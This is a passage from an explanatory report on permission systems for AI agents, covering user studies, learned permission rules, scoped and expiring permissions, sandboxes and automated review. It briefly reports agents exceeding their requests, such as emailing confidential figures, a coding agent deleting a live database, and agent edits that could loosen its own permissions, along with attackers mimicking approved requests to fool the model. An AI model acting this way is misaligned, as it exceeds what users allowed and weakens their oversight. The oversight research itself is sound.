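A user who sets private messages to "ask" can decide once the details are known, but one who expects to give in to a convenient request has a reason to choose "never". *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) used this difference to test whether people disclose data because of temptation or because they don't know the risks. People who foresee temptation should pay to commit themselves early, while people who expect useful information should pay to wait.

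Cofone offered 357 Americans a $5 Starbucks card, or a $7 card if they let a promotional website publish their name and favourite drink. They could choose at once or wait a week for an email with details about the website. Everyone received the card at the same time, so waiting to choose didn't delay the reward. For some people, Cofone took $1 off the cards if they waited, and for others, $1 off if they chose at once:

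| Condition | Chose privacy at once | Chose disclosure at once | Waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| Waiting cost $1 | 20% | 65% | 14% |
| Choosing at once cost $1 | 10% | 29% | 61% |

Cofone concludes that people mostly value flexibility, and that uncertainty drives their choices more than temptation does. The jump from 22% to 61% only weakly supports this, because anyone who wanted the extra dollar and didn't mind answering an email would also have waited. A better comparison is between people who gave up $1 to wait (14%) and those who gave up $1 to lock in privacy (10%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

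The evidence on uncertainty is mixed. Cofone cites experiments in which people chose more privacy when information about it was easy to see, but more information didn't have that effect on the students in Athey and colleagues' study.

A user may approve an agent's request that they had expected to refuse. The ask rule worked as intended if they learned something new from the request, but "never" would have served them better if they gave in to convenience. A researcher could show users their approvals a day later, with the same facts, and ask whether they would approve again. Regret would suggest temptation or carelessness, though a user might also regret a sensible decision that turned out badly.

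### Telling an agent or showing it

A user can also describe what they want and let the agent apply the description, or let the agent infer their preferences from past choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared these two approaches using choices between lotteries.

Participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, with the odds, prizes and summary statistics on the screen. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their own choices while writing and had to spend at least a minute on the page. After that, they decided whether an agent should receive their choices or their instructions. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves, without knowing that the researchers would compare these with the agents' predictions.

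The bonus came from one lottery, drawn either from the participant's own new choices or from those an agent had made for them. This gave participants a reason to choose carefully and write useful instructions. Of the 296 who finished, Ellis and Huang excluded six whose instructions were uninformative and 23 who pasted in text, leaving 267.

The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Ellis and Huang measured how many of each person's new choices an agent predicted correctly:

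| What the agent received | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy past choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the past choices | 73% |
| All 13 past choices | 74% |

The three-point advantage of choices over written instructions was statistically significant but small. Two past choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the harder questions or from questions designed to reveal departures from standard economic theory. Easy questions helped less because nearly everyone answers them the same way.

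People's difficulty with writing instructions seems to explain most of the gap. When an AI wrote the instructions from the same 13 choices, they worked about as well as the choices did. The AI's instructions were also much longer, averaging 1,546 characters compared with 239 for the ones people wrote.

The advantage of choices was larger for people whose preferences didn't fit the standard theory. Someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair divides both chances of winning by four, so under the standard theory the preference shouldn't change. Among people who showed no such patterns, choices and instructions worked about equally well. Each additional pattern lowered accuracy by 4.1 points for instructions and 2.6 points for choices.

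Participants were poor judges of which method suited them. Basing the agent on past choices worked better for 46% of people, basing it on instructions worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Among people for whom the methods differed, only 56% picked the better agent, not reliably more than the 50% expected from guessing. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong.

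The published figures also show how much to trust either method when they disagree, which happened in 25% of cases. Each question had two options, so exactly one prediction was right whenever the agents disagreed. If the choice-based agent was right in a share *q* of those cases, its overall advantage was

0.25 · (2q − 1) = 0.03

This gives *q* = 56%. When the agents agreed, they were right about 80% of the time. When they disagree, it is therefore better to ask the user than to trust the record of past choices.

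When a user's written instructions conflicted with their past choices, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang suggest that differences in training explain the gap, but they didn't test this. Unless a product sets its own policy, the choice of model may partly determine whether an agent follows a user's instructions or their past choices.

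### Why permissions may be different

The lottery experiment is hard to apply to private messages. Participants could see every prize and probability, whereas a user rarely knows how likely an agent is to misuse a message. Participants also made only a few paid choices, with breaks in between. When a user approves a search among dozens of other requests, the approval may reflect their workload more than their preferences.

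Past approvals can also look more informative than they are. Users of Claude Code approve more than 90% of permission requests, so a program that always predicted approval would nearly always be right, but it would miss every refusal, and refusals are the decisions that matter most for permissions.

Instructions may have an advantage with permissions that they lacked with lotteries. It is hard to describe an attitude to risk precisely enough to settle 13 different gambles, but easy to write "never open messages from my doctor". If the doctor hasn't written recently, the user's past choices may not reveal that wish.

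The experiment also treats the participant's later choices as the correct answer. That is reasonable for measuring prediction, but it gives an agent credit for copying a choice the person would regard as a mistake. The experiment therefore can't show whether the agent should follow what users say or what they do.

### Which should govern the agent?

The argument for relying on users' choices is that they involve real tradeoffs. A user who writes "never read my messages" may not have considered how often the agent will need an address or a booking code from those messages. If the user then carefully approves twenty narrow searches, the instruction was probably too broad. Relying on choices also spares users from having to put their preferences into words.

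A user's choice can reflect fatigue or a default, and it shows only what the user preferred among the options available. If the agent offers access to all messages or none, approval doesn't show that the user wanted it to read all of them. Stating preferences in advance lets users think before a request interrupts them and cover cases that haven't yet come up. But stated preferences can be vague, or may not account for drawbacks that the user discovers only later.

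Part of the disagreement comes from treating every statement as a prediction. "I usually don't mind" is evidence about what the user wants, and better evidence can outweigh it. "Never read my messages" is a decision about what the agent may do. An agent that opened them because it predicted approval would break the rule even if the prediction was right. The user may have written the rule because they expected to be careless later. If past choices conflict with such a rule, the agent has good reason to suggest changing it, but should still follow it unless the user agrees.

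*Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), by the economists Bernheim and Rangel, offers a method for ranking options when a person's choices conflict. An analyst can first exclude choices made under conditions unsuitable for judging welfare, such as when the person misunderstood the options. One option then counts as better for the person only if they never pick the other when both are available. If the remaining choices still conflict, the method doesn't rank the two options.

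Setting a rule is also a choice, so when a user's rule conflicts with their later approvals, both can be tested for whether the user understood what they were choosing. An approval that the user clicked without reading wouldn't count, and neither would a "never" rule from someone who wrongly believed that the agent would forward every message to its maker. If the user understood the agent when they wrote the rule and read each later request before approving it, both choices count, but neither shows which arrangement is better for the user.

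It is hard to decide under what conditions a user's answer should count as valid. A company that wants more access could dismiss refusals as confusion and accept hurried approvals as genuine. To prevent this, it would have to set the conditions before seeing the answers and apply them equally to approvals and refusals. For example, if it rejects approvals given within two seconds, it would have to reject refusals given that quickly too. Even then, an agent may have to act before anyone has decided whether an answer is valid. The agent can run a refused search later, but it can't undo having read a private message, which favours keeping the messages closed until the user decides.

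## Rules learned from a user's earlier decisions

Users who dislike both writing rules and answering permission requests could let software infer rules from their earlier decisions. If a user has let an agent read the calendar while booking five trips in a row, the software might propose a rule, such as "allow reading the calendar when I book travel", and wait for the user to accept it. Or it might apply the rule without asking, and the user would notice only that the requests had stopped.

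In the lottery experiment, past choices predicted later ones slightly better than written instructions did, which gives some support to learning rules from a user's earlier decisions. Researchers have studied this approach longest on phones.

### From one answer to a rule on phones

Phones already reuse a user's earlier decisions in a simple way. When an app first asks for the user's location, the phone applies the answer to all the app's later location requests. A person who shares their location to find a nearby restaurant may also be letting the app read it later for advertising.

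Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, measured how many requests a single permission decision has to cover. They gave 36 people modified Android phones for a week and logged 27 million requests by apps for protected resources, or over 100,000 per person per day. Three-quarters of the requests came when the user had no sign that the app was running. Prompting users only for the most sensitive permissions, but on every request, would have interrupted them roughly every 20 seconds.

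Afterwards, participants looked at screenshots taken during 423 sensitive requests and said which requests they would have blocked. They would have blocked 35% overall, and 30 of the 36 people would have blocked at least one. They objected to 43% of the requests from apps they couldn't see, compared with 29% from visible apps, so an answer given while using an app is a poor guide to what the person wants at other times. Scores on two privacy questionnaires had no significant relationship with how much people wanted to block. But people differed a lot from one another, so the researchers concluded that a system would have to learn from each user's own decisions.

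Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) tried this in a larger study, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*. They followed 131 people for an average of 32 days and asked them at most once a day about a request an app had just made. Participants wanted to refuse 60% of the 4,224 requests, but their answers had no effect on what the app received. They would probably have refused less often if refusing could have stopped an app from working.

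A rule based on the first answer for each app and type of data matched 84.6% of later answers for the median participant. About half the participants, whom the researchers call *Defaulters*, allowed or refused nearly everything, and the rule matched 93.3% of their answers. It matched 64.5% of answers from the rest, called *Contextuals*, who considered factors such as whether the app was visible.

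Wijesekera and colleagues then trained a model on other people's answers and up to 12 of the user's own. Its inputs also included the type of data, the time of day, whether the app was visible and how often people had refused similar requests. With 12 answers from the user, the model was 96.8% accurate. Even a less accurate version reduced the share of decisions that exposed data against the user's wishes from 10% to 4.2%.

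Software can also use a *privacy profile*, which groups users with similar preferences. In 2016, Liu, Andersen and colleagues tested an assistant that recommended phone settings based on each user's profile. According to Wijesekera and colleagues, the assistant made people more aware of what their apps accessed, but each recommendation covered an app's access in every situation. The participants were also unusually concerned about privacy and good with technology. An earlier model by Liu and colleagues left out cases where someone refused an app a permission and later allowed it. Such reversals happen nearly half the time, so leaving them out makes people look more predictable than they are.

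### What people let an agent share

Phones ask permission for a few fixed kinds of data, but an agent may need almost anything the user has told it. Wu and colleagues recruited 205 US adults online, dropped two for invalid answers, and had the rest "train" an imaginary personal assistant. Participants first chose which tools and data the assistant would need for several tasks. They then answered 20 questions about which data it could share, with four options for each item: "Yes, always share", "Yes, but ask me next time", "No, but ask me next time" and "No, never share".

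In five of the 20 questions, the assistant also asked for data the task didn't need. Wu and colleagues began with questions about privacy to make people more careful, and every permission question warned that the assistant or its tools might collect too much. For data that the tasks did need, people gave these lasting permissions and refusals:

| Area of life | Always share | Never share |
|---|---|---|
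| Entertainment | 55.6% | 2.9% |
| Health and fitness | 48.9% | 7.7% |
| Smart home | 41.6% | 9.3% |
| Travel | 36.0% | 10.5% |
| Shopping | 32.2% | 12.0% |
| Work and productivity | 30.8% | 8.6% |
| Social | 30.4% | 8.1% |
| Finance | 22.2% | 16.9% |
| All | 33.8% | 10.7% |

The remaining 55.5% of answers applied only once, so more than half the time people wanted the assistant to ask again.

The area of life a request concerns, such as travel, only roughly predicts whether someone will allow it. Within travel, people chose "always" for 43.9% of requests involving a calendar but only 17.8% of those involving cloud storage, where the assistant would fetch documents such as passport scans.

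People were often wrong about what a task required. They shared unnecessary data 78.2% of the time when they thought it was necessary, and about 38% of the time even when they correctly judged it unnecessary. They were more guarded with the most sensitive data, and withheld social security numbers about 46% of the time, even though the assistant sometimes needed them.

The assistant's mistakes seem to have made some people warier. On ordinary questions, 82.8% of participants chose "always share" at least once and 68% chose "never share" at least once. On questions that included unnecessary data, 74.4% chose "always share" and 78.8% chose "never share" at least once. There were fewer questions of this kind, so people had fewer chances to choose either option, which may explain some of the drop in "always share" but not the rise in "never share".

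### Predicting the next answer

Wu and colleagues built a system that used OpenAI's o3-mini, a language model, to predict these answers. They gave it a description of the user, including age group, education and attitudes to AI and privacy, and a list of the user's past decisions, with the task, tool and data involved in each. The system predicted whether the user would share the next item and gave a confidence score.

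They combined this with collaborative filtering, a method common in recommendation systems that predicts a person's answers on new items from those of people who answered similarly before. They gave sufficiently reliable predictions to the language model as extra examples. Including the less reliable ones made the results worse.

| Information about the user's past decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
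| None | 66.9% |
| Decisions from 1–4 tasks | 77.7% |
| Decisions from 4–16 tasks | 85.1% |
| Decisions from 4–16 tasks, high-confidence predictions only | 94.4% |

Data from a user's first few tasks improved the model's accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, but from a low starting point. People had allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 items in the test, so a program that allowed everything would have scored 69.3%, more than the model did without any history. The model was still more useful than that program because it correctly refused about 69% of the items people wanted to withhold.

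The high-confidence predictions covered only 25.9% of requests, so a user who relied on them would still have to answer about three in four. The two accuracy figures imply that the model was right on about 82% of the remaining requests.

The test counted only "always" and "never" answers, from the 181 people who gave them on at least five tasks. It therefore measured how well the model predicts a firm answer when the user has one. In more than half of the survey answers, the user wanted to be asked again next time, so neither "allow" nor "refuse" would have been the right rule. A product would also have to recognise those cases, and Wu and colleagues didn't test whether their model could. All the answers came from a single session, so the result may not hold as people's preferences change.

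Accuracy varied widely between people and kinds of data. The model was right every time for 12.7% of users but only 49% of the time for one user whose answers differed greatly between areas of life. It predicted every decision about fitness goals correctly, but only 59.1% of those about payment details. It wrongly refused 87.5% of the payment details that people were willing to share.

### What 85% accuracy means over 100 decisions

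If an agent made 100 requests in the same proportions as in Wu and colleagues' test, the user would allow about 69 and refuse about 31. The model would wrongly approve about 4.7 of the 31 (15.2%) and wrongly refuse about 10.3 of the 69 (14.8%).

The two kinds of mistake rarely cost the same, since a user can usually reverse a refusal but not a disclosure. In this example, a wrong refusal costs $1, a wrong approval costs $10, and answering a request costs 10 cents:

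| Arrangement | Mistakes | Questions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 31 wrong approvals | 0 | $307 |
| Refuse everything | 69 wrong refusals | 0 | $69 |
| Model decides everything | 4.7 wrong approvals, 10.3 wrong refusals | 0 | $57 |
| Model decides when confident, user decides the rest | 1.5 of either kind | 74 | $9–22 |
| User decides everything | None | 100 | $10 |

The last two rows assume the user never makes a mistake. In the fourth row, the first figure in the range applies if all the model's mistakes are wrong refusals, and the second applies if they are all wrong approvals.

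With these weights for wrong approvals and wrong refusals, letting the model decide everything is only slightly better than refusing everything. If a wrong approval is more than about 13 times as bad as a wrong refusal, refusing everything is better. A product could make the model more reluctant to approve actions, but the model would then refuse more of what the user wants.

Compared with asking a careful user, automating a decision saves the cost of answering, *c*, but risks a mistake. If the model's accuracy is *a* and its average mistake costs *M*, automation pays only if

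M < c/(1−a)

If *c* is 10 cents, the average mistake must cost less than 67 cents at 85.1% accuracy, or less than $1.79 at 94.4% accuracy. It could be reasonable to use a model like this to choose whether to share someone's taste in films, but not their passport number.

### Copying careless answers

The calculation counts a prediction as correct whenever it matches the user's answer, even if that answer was a mistake. People in the survey shared unnecessary data 78.2% of the time when they thought the task needed it. A model that predicted their answers perfectly would share that data just as often, without giving them another chance to notice the mistake.

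Fatigue causes the same problem. Some practitioners say they approve requests by default, and the model would learn to do the same from their records. Among phone users, the model was close to 100% accurate for Defaulters after only six answers. Some Defaulters probably had simple, firm preferences, but others may just have pressed the same button every day, so high accuracy can be a sign that people weren't paying attention.

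A mistaken rule can also persist. Once the model starts allowing a kind of action, the user no longer sees those requests and can't refuse them, so the record of the user's decisions never shows that the rule was wrong.

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that adjusts how often it stops for approval. A small statistical model scores each proposed action using 13 features, including the size and type of the change, the user's earlier approvals and refusals of similar actions, and whether security is involved. In the paper's test, the agent inferred from a history with at least 90% approvals that the developer wanted fewer interruptions. Claude Code users approve more than 90% of requests, so many of them would reach that threshold with similar requests, whether or not they read what they approved. To limit this risk, the agent keeps some checks, such as those on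 security-sensitive files, even for developers who approve nearly everything.

Individual rules can also rest on very little evidence. Shukla and colleagues give an example in which five approvals make the agent less likely to ask about a particular file. But a user who would refuse 45% of such requests still has a 5% chance of approving five in a row. The agent would need about 300 approvals in a row to rule out a refusal rate of 1% by the same standard. Both figures assume that the requests are alike and that the user judges each one separately. If the user is approving out of habit, even 300 approvals are weak evidence of what the user would allow after considering the request.

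### Learning from better evidence

One remedy is to learn only from decisions the user has clearly thought about. Hedwig records how carefully a developer reviews a change, as well as the final answer. The event-planning agent in *DoubleAgents* (2025) learns from users' edits to its plans and emails, summarising each edit in a short statement that it considers in later plans. An edit is better evidence of attention than a click, because people usually have to read an email to rewrite it. But if a user sends an email unchanged, the agent still can't tell whether they read it.

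Asking fewer questions may also produce better answers, because users have less opportunity to become habituated to being asked. In the phone study, a model trained on a random selection of answers needed about 24 questions per person and was wrong 7.6% of the time. When Wijesekera and colleagues used only the first answer for each new combination of app, data and visibility, the model needed about nine questions and was wrong 3.2% of the time. The test cases also differed, so the selection method may not explain the whole improvement.

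Users can make mistakes even when they answer carefully. Wu and colleagues had warned their participants about unnecessary data, but many still shared it because they misunderstood what the task needed. A system would also have to check whether the data was necessary before treating an approval as a precedent, and it can't determine that from the record of the user's decisions.

### Letting the user confirm the rule

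A system could also show users the rule it has inferred and apply it only if they agree. Hedwig does this for rules that developers type themselves. If a developer writes "never write to files under config/prod/", Hedwig shows how it has interpreted the instruction before saving it as a hard limit that the learned model can't override.

The preferences it infers from behaviour take effect without this step, but developers can inspect them and revoke them one topic at a time. After a developer revokes trust in changes to a program's public interface, the agent asks about every such change, even if the developer approved many before. Michael and Roesner list this kind of continuing control over earlier permissions as one of the four main concerns in the research and products they reviewed.

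A proposed rule should be narrow enough for the user to foresee what it will allow. "Allow reading the calendar when I book travel" is safer than "allow reading the calendar", but the system will have fewer past decisions to support it. Narrow rules therefore take longer to learn and prevent fewer permission requests. Users might also accept a proposed rule as carelessly as they approve single actions, and a careless "yes" to a rule does more damage because the rule applies repeatedly.

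*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for comparing ways to involve users in an agent's permissions. The researchers tested six permission assistants in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. User input could greatly improve privacy and security, and AI help could make decisions less demanding, but no assistant was best in every situation. They also concluded that designers must allow for users growing tired of requests.

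### Asking when the prediction is uncertain

Wu and colleagues suggest automating only high-confidence predictions and leaving the rest to the user. There is some evidence that confidence scores can identify the people whose decisions a model predicts poorly. After each of the 131 phone users had answered 12 questions, the model made low-confidence predictions for only ten of them. Its median accuracy was about 60% for those ten and 98% for everyone else. Asking the ten more questions might not have improved the predictions, because their answers may have been random or depended on something left out of the model.

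But the score measures how predictable the user's answer is, not how safe the action is. If a user always approves requests without reading them, the model should be highly confident that they will approve a harmful one too. Brigham and colleagues give the example of an email asking an agent to forward the details of a family reunion. Perhaps only the user knows whether the sender is a relative. If the user has often forwarded such details to relatives, the model could confidently send them to a stranger. An attacker could exploit this by imitating requests the user usually approves. Wijesekera and colleagues' accuracy figures apply only when nobody is trying to fool the model.

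In Hedwig's demonstration, actions with a score above 0.90 ran silently and those below 0.20 required approval. Uncertain actions, with scores in between, ran and appeared in a summary for the developer to inspect afterwards. Inspecting actions afterwards may be acceptable for code that a developer can restore, but it would be too late for a sent email. Hedwig doesn't yet account for whether a change can be reversed.

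Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks with 11 changes to files. They trained it on invented decisions by a cautious developer and a permissive one, and gave Claude Code written instructions describing the same preferences. Another language model decided which changes each developer would want to review:

| Developer and system | Necessary check-ins made | Unnecessary check-ins |
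|---|---|---|
| Cautious, Hedwig | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| Cautious, Claude Code | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Permissive, Hedwig | None needed | 4 |
| Permissive, Claude Code | None needed | 0 |

Hedwig protected the cautious developer better but interrupted the permissive one unnecessarily. The comparison was small, with one run per case, and left out Claude Code's ordinary permission requests, which could have stopped the changes Claude Code missed.

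Hedwig learned its weights from a similar set of invented decisions, in which the cautious developer refused risky kinds of change. Yet training made the system more likely to approve an action because its type was risky. Its increased caution after earlier refusals may have offset this. With so few decisions to learn from, a system can behave sensibly in a test and still have learned the wrong reason for a refusal.

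## Arrangements between asking every time and a fixed rule

Learned rules require software to guess what the user wants. Other arrangements reduce permission requests by letting one decision cover several actions, by delaying the check, or by having a model do the check.

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian examined 59 papers, 21 products and 26 security plug-ins as of April 2026. Sixteen of the products let users limit what the agent can reach, 15 ask for approval during the task, and 14 accept written rules. By their count, none of the products had a model check each action against the user's request. That count seems too low, since Anthropic had begun offering automated review in Claude Code in March.

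The arrangements differ in what they ask of the user and what they leave open:

| Arrangement | What the user decides | When | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Whether the proposed steps are right | Before the work starts | How the agent carries out each step |
| Limited permission | Which recipient, folder or amount to allow | In advance or at the first request | Everything within the limit |
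| Expiring permission | Whether to allow access for now | Again after each expiry | Everything until the expiry |
| Delay or undo | Whether to stop or reverse an action | Just before or after it happens | Every action the user doesn't look at |
| Confined workspace | Which files and connections the agent can reach | At set-up | Everything inside the workspace |
| Automated review | Which rules and exceptions apply | In advance, and after repeated blocks | Most single actions, which a model decides |

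### Approving a plan

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan, but normally can't edit the project until the user approves the plan. The user can rewrite the plan first, then approve it and let the agent continue in auto mode, approve it but review each edit, or send the agent back to planning.

According to Anthropic, approving a plan switches the session to the mode the user picked but doesn't turn the plan into a list of permitted actions. If a user approves a plan to change three files and chooses auto mode, the agent can still edit a fourth file in the same folder without asking. Devin, another coding agent, has the user review both the plan and the finished code.

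An agent often has to gather information before it can write a good plan. For the Lisbon trip, it has to search for flights before it can propose a flight. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests approval in stages. The user first allows limited exploration, then the agent looks for a plan that needs no further access and makes a separate request for anything more. One approval could also cover several related actions, such as reserving a seat and paying for it, as long as the conditions of the approval still hold. The paper presents both ideas as open research problems.

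Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, so at least some users read them. But there seems to be no experiment comparing how many harmful actions get through with plan approval and with case-by-case confirmation.

### Permissions with limits

Clicking "Always allow" for a file-search tool often lets it search every folder it can reach. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system that offers narrower choices. If an agent tries to search a sales folder, for example, the user can allow searches in that folder only.

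ConLeash describes each action by where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the action does, such as reading or deleting. An action runs without asking the user only if an earlier permission covers it in all four respects. For example, permission to read files in the sales folder covers reading another file there, but not deleting it or reading a file elsewhere. Users can also write rules in plain language that forbid actions, and these override every permission. A language model translates actions and rules into this form and ordinary code then makes the decision, but a bad translation can still lead to the wrong one.

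Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 16 people, recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn. Each person did three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow" buttons, using recorded agent actions. In four of the six tasks, the agent eventually went beyond the request, for example by emailing confidential figures to outside contractors.

| | Ordinary buttons | ConLeash |
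|---|---|---|
| Decisions in which people chose "Always Allow" | 13.3% | 46.3% |
| Median confidence that later actions would stay within what they intended (out of 5) | 3 | 5 |
| People who preferred it | 0 | 15 |

Under ConLeash, 41.9% of actions ran without a request because earlier permissions covered them. People seem much more willing to give lasting permission when it is narrow and they can see a concrete case. In Yan's experiment, people set rules for broad categories before seeing any actions, and only 10 of the 140 rules were "allow".

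The study doesn't show that people were safer with ConLeash. Li and colleagues report which permissions participants chose, but not how often they refused the unwanted actions when ConLeash prompted them again. One of the researchers was on a video call with them throughout, which may have made them more careful or kinder about the new design. All 16 participants said they would trust ConLeash over an automated reviewer if the reviewer classified an action as safe but ConLeash prompted them for permission. However, this choice was hypothetical, and being cautious had no downside.

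Participants also wrote 48 "never" rules for three tasks with a live agent, and ConLeash enforced 45 of them. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague. ConLeash also can't express some clear limits, such as "allow for today".

The researchers then replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers, with 1,435 actions in total. By their definition, 291 of these went beyond an earlier permission. ConLeash detected 278 of the 291, and Claude Code's auto mode stopped six. Auto mode checks for dangerous actions, while ConLeash checks for actions that no earlier permission covers, many of which the user might allow. The 285 actions that auto mode didn't stop were therefore not necessarily harmful. If each ConLeash detection led to a request, developers would answer between five and six requests in an average session of about 29 actions.

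Phones offer better evidence that people can choose sensible limits. *Approximate vs Precise* (Berke and Johnson, 2026) showed 2,579 US Android users location requests from three imaginary apps, with approximate and precise location side by side and neither preselected. Among those who allowed access, 90.7% gave the ride-hailing app their precise location, while 71.3% gave the local news app only an approximate one. But 57% also gave some location access to a wallpaper app that didn't need it. People were better at choosing how much to share than at noticing when they didn't need to share at all. The reason given in the request made no detectable difference, and only 32% could identify the last reason they had seen.

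A limit also has to keep covering the same actions after the user agrees to it. Android groups permissions, and an app that has one permission in a group can gain others in that group without asking. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (2026) found that 17% of about 2.2 million apps with several versions had gained permissions this way. An agent's permission could widen similarly if a connected service added a bulk-mail tool to a "messages" category the user had already allowed.

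### Twenty-one messages a day

Suppose an agent sends 20 messages a day to three colleagues and one to a stranger, and the user approves them all. Under a rule limited by recipient, the agent could message those three colleagues without asking but would need approval to message anyone else.

To compare the costs using invented figures, suppose one message in 1,000 contains something it shouldn't. The mistake costs $50 if the message goes to a colleague and $2,000 if it goes to a stranger. Answering a request costs 10 cents, and the user never refuses a good message.

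| | Ask rule | Allow rule | Rule limited by recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 21 | 0 | 1 |
| Messages sent without the user's review | 0 | 21 | 20 |
| Who can receive an unreviewed message | Nobody | Anyone | Three colleagues |
| Daily cost if the user catches 13.6% of bad messages | $4.69 | $3.00 | $2.83 |
| Daily cost if the user catches 90% | $2.40 | $3.00 | $1.30 |

The limited rule costs least in both cases. Asking about a message to a colleague prevents at most 5 cents of expected harm, which is less than the cost of answering. The limited rule's advantage is probably larger than the table shows, because someone who gets one request a day is likely to read it more carefully than someone who gets 21. An allow rule would also let the agent write to any number of other strangers.

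The limited rule still doesn't stop the agent from sending the wrong content. If one of the colleagues must not see the salary file, the user needs a second limit on what the agent may attach. If each mistake sent to a colleague costs $200, an attentive user who catches 90% of mistakes would do better to review every message.

### Permissions that expire

A permission can end after one use, after a session or after a period of disuse. On iPhones, "Allow Once" gives an app the user's location for one session, according to Apple's *About privacy and Location Services on iOS, iPadOS and watchOS*. Android 11 and later versions withdraw permissions from apps that the user hasn't opened for a few months. Google (2021) announced that it would extend this feature to billions of older devices from December of that year.

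People have trouble withdrawing permissions themselves, partly because they forget them. Prange, Knierim and colleagues (2024), in *I do (not) need that Feature!*, followed 132 Android users, mostly young Europeans, for two weeks. When the researchers asked about a permission an app currently had, in 49% of cases participants knew it was on, in 21% they thought it was off, and in the rest they didn't know.

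The same study suggests that automatic reset accounts for only a small share of permission removals. Apps on phones with Android 11 or 12 lost 808 permissions during the two weeks, and at most 32 of these (4%) belonged to apps the person hadn't used in that time. Users presumably withdrew most of the others, although daily questions about permissions may have encouraged them to do so. The researchers found no sign of one-time permissions, but their app checked each phone only every two hours and could easily have missed them.

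Few people seem to choose one-time access when an app plainly needs their location. Foursquare's *iOS 14.5 Update* reports that 87% of new users of the company's two location apps in November 2020 chose "Always" or "While Using", leaving at most 13% for one-time access and refusals combined. Those apps exist to find nearby places, so the share choosing one-time access may be higher in other apps.

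Apple also asks users to reconsider permissions they have already granted, while leaving those permissions in effect. From time to time, the phone shows a map of where an app has tracked them in the background and asks whether to continue. After this feature arrived with iOS 13, apps' success rates in getting background access fell below 50%, according to MacRumors' *New Figures Suggest Apple's Location Privacy Controls in iOS 13 Are Working* (2020). In PhoneArena's *New feature has dropped the collection of iOS users' location data*, the head of Teemo, a company that makes location-tracking software, put the earlier rate at close to 100%. The reminders probably contributed to the drop, but the earlier figure was three years old and iOS 13 also introduced "Allow Once".

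Coding agents have begun to offer a similar choice. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex distinguish a single approval from one that lasts for a session or longer. Letting permissions expire adds requests, though the increase can be small. If the permissions for the three colleagues in the example ended every night, the user would answer four requests a day instead of one, still far fewer than 21.

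Permissions that don't expire mostly accumulate. Wang, Li and Tian found that most products make it easy to widen an agent's permissions during a session but not to narrow them. They count only two products that let users narrow permissions at all, and suggest warning people when their "always allow" clicks have added up to much broader access.

### Cancelling and undoing

An agent could also announce an action, wait 30 seconds, and go ahead unless the user cancels. This saves the user from answering, but silence then counts as consent.

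To see when such a delay would help, let *G* be the user's gain per action from being asked rather than relying on an allow rule. *G* equals the left side of the earlier break-even condition minus the right side.

If the user looks at a random share *w* of the announcements, and the wait costs *s* per action, the delay gains

w·G − s

Asking every time is better when *G* is positive, and an allow rule is better when *G* is negative. A delay therefore helps only if users look at the right announcements, for example because they notice an unfamiliar recipient. It could also help when permission requests would hold up the work for hours, but then the user is probably away and can't cancel. There appears to be no published data on how often users of agents cancel in time.

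When users can undo an agent's actions, they have longer to notice mistakes. In one of Claude Code's modes, the agent can edit and delete files in the working folder without asking, and the developer reviews the changes later. Version control, which keeps earlier versions of a project, can restore a deleted file only if someone saved it there first, so a developer may find a mistaken deletion during review and be unable to reverse it.

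The practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* considered the type of action, its possible consequences and whether they could recover from them. The paper suggests that permission requests should show whether the user can reverse an action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) proposes using reversibility and potential damage to sort actions into those the agent may take without asking, those that need approval and those it may never take. Categories that are too coarse block safe actions, but very fine ones are hard to maintain.

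### A workspace where nothing needs asking

A confined workspace, such as Codex's sandbox, lets the agent work freely inside set limits and ask only when it needs to go outside them. According to Wang, Li and Tian, Anthropic reports that such a workspace cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84%, though this figure doesn't measure harm.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific tool that works this way. By default, its agents can edit the user's workflow and data folders without asking, but must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder or submitting a computing job. The developers added the rule about other folders after using the system, because changing certain files there could loosen an agent's own permissions.

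A workspace limits where an agent can do damage, but it doesn't keep the agent to its task. Several practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* had seen agents do more than they asked while staying inside the permitted folders. An agent with permission to edit a folder could rewrite a whole report there when the user only wanted one date corrected.

The boundary also has to be in the right place. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025, which Wang, Li and Tian attribute to a workspace that included the database. But a tight workspace requires the user to configure each new capability, and some jobs can't be done inside one. The Lisbon trip needs airline websites, a calendar and a payment card, all of which lie outside any folder.

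### How automated review works in Claude Code

Automated review leaves the agent free to act outside its workspace, with a model checking the riskier actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, each proposed action goes through these steps, with a few exceptions:

1. The user's own rules come first. A never rule blocks the action, an ask rule sends a permission request, and a narrow allow rule, such as one for running a project's tests, lets it run.
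2. If no rule applies, the agent can read files and edit those in its working folder without review, apart from certain protected files. It asks the user the first time it wants to read something outside that folder.
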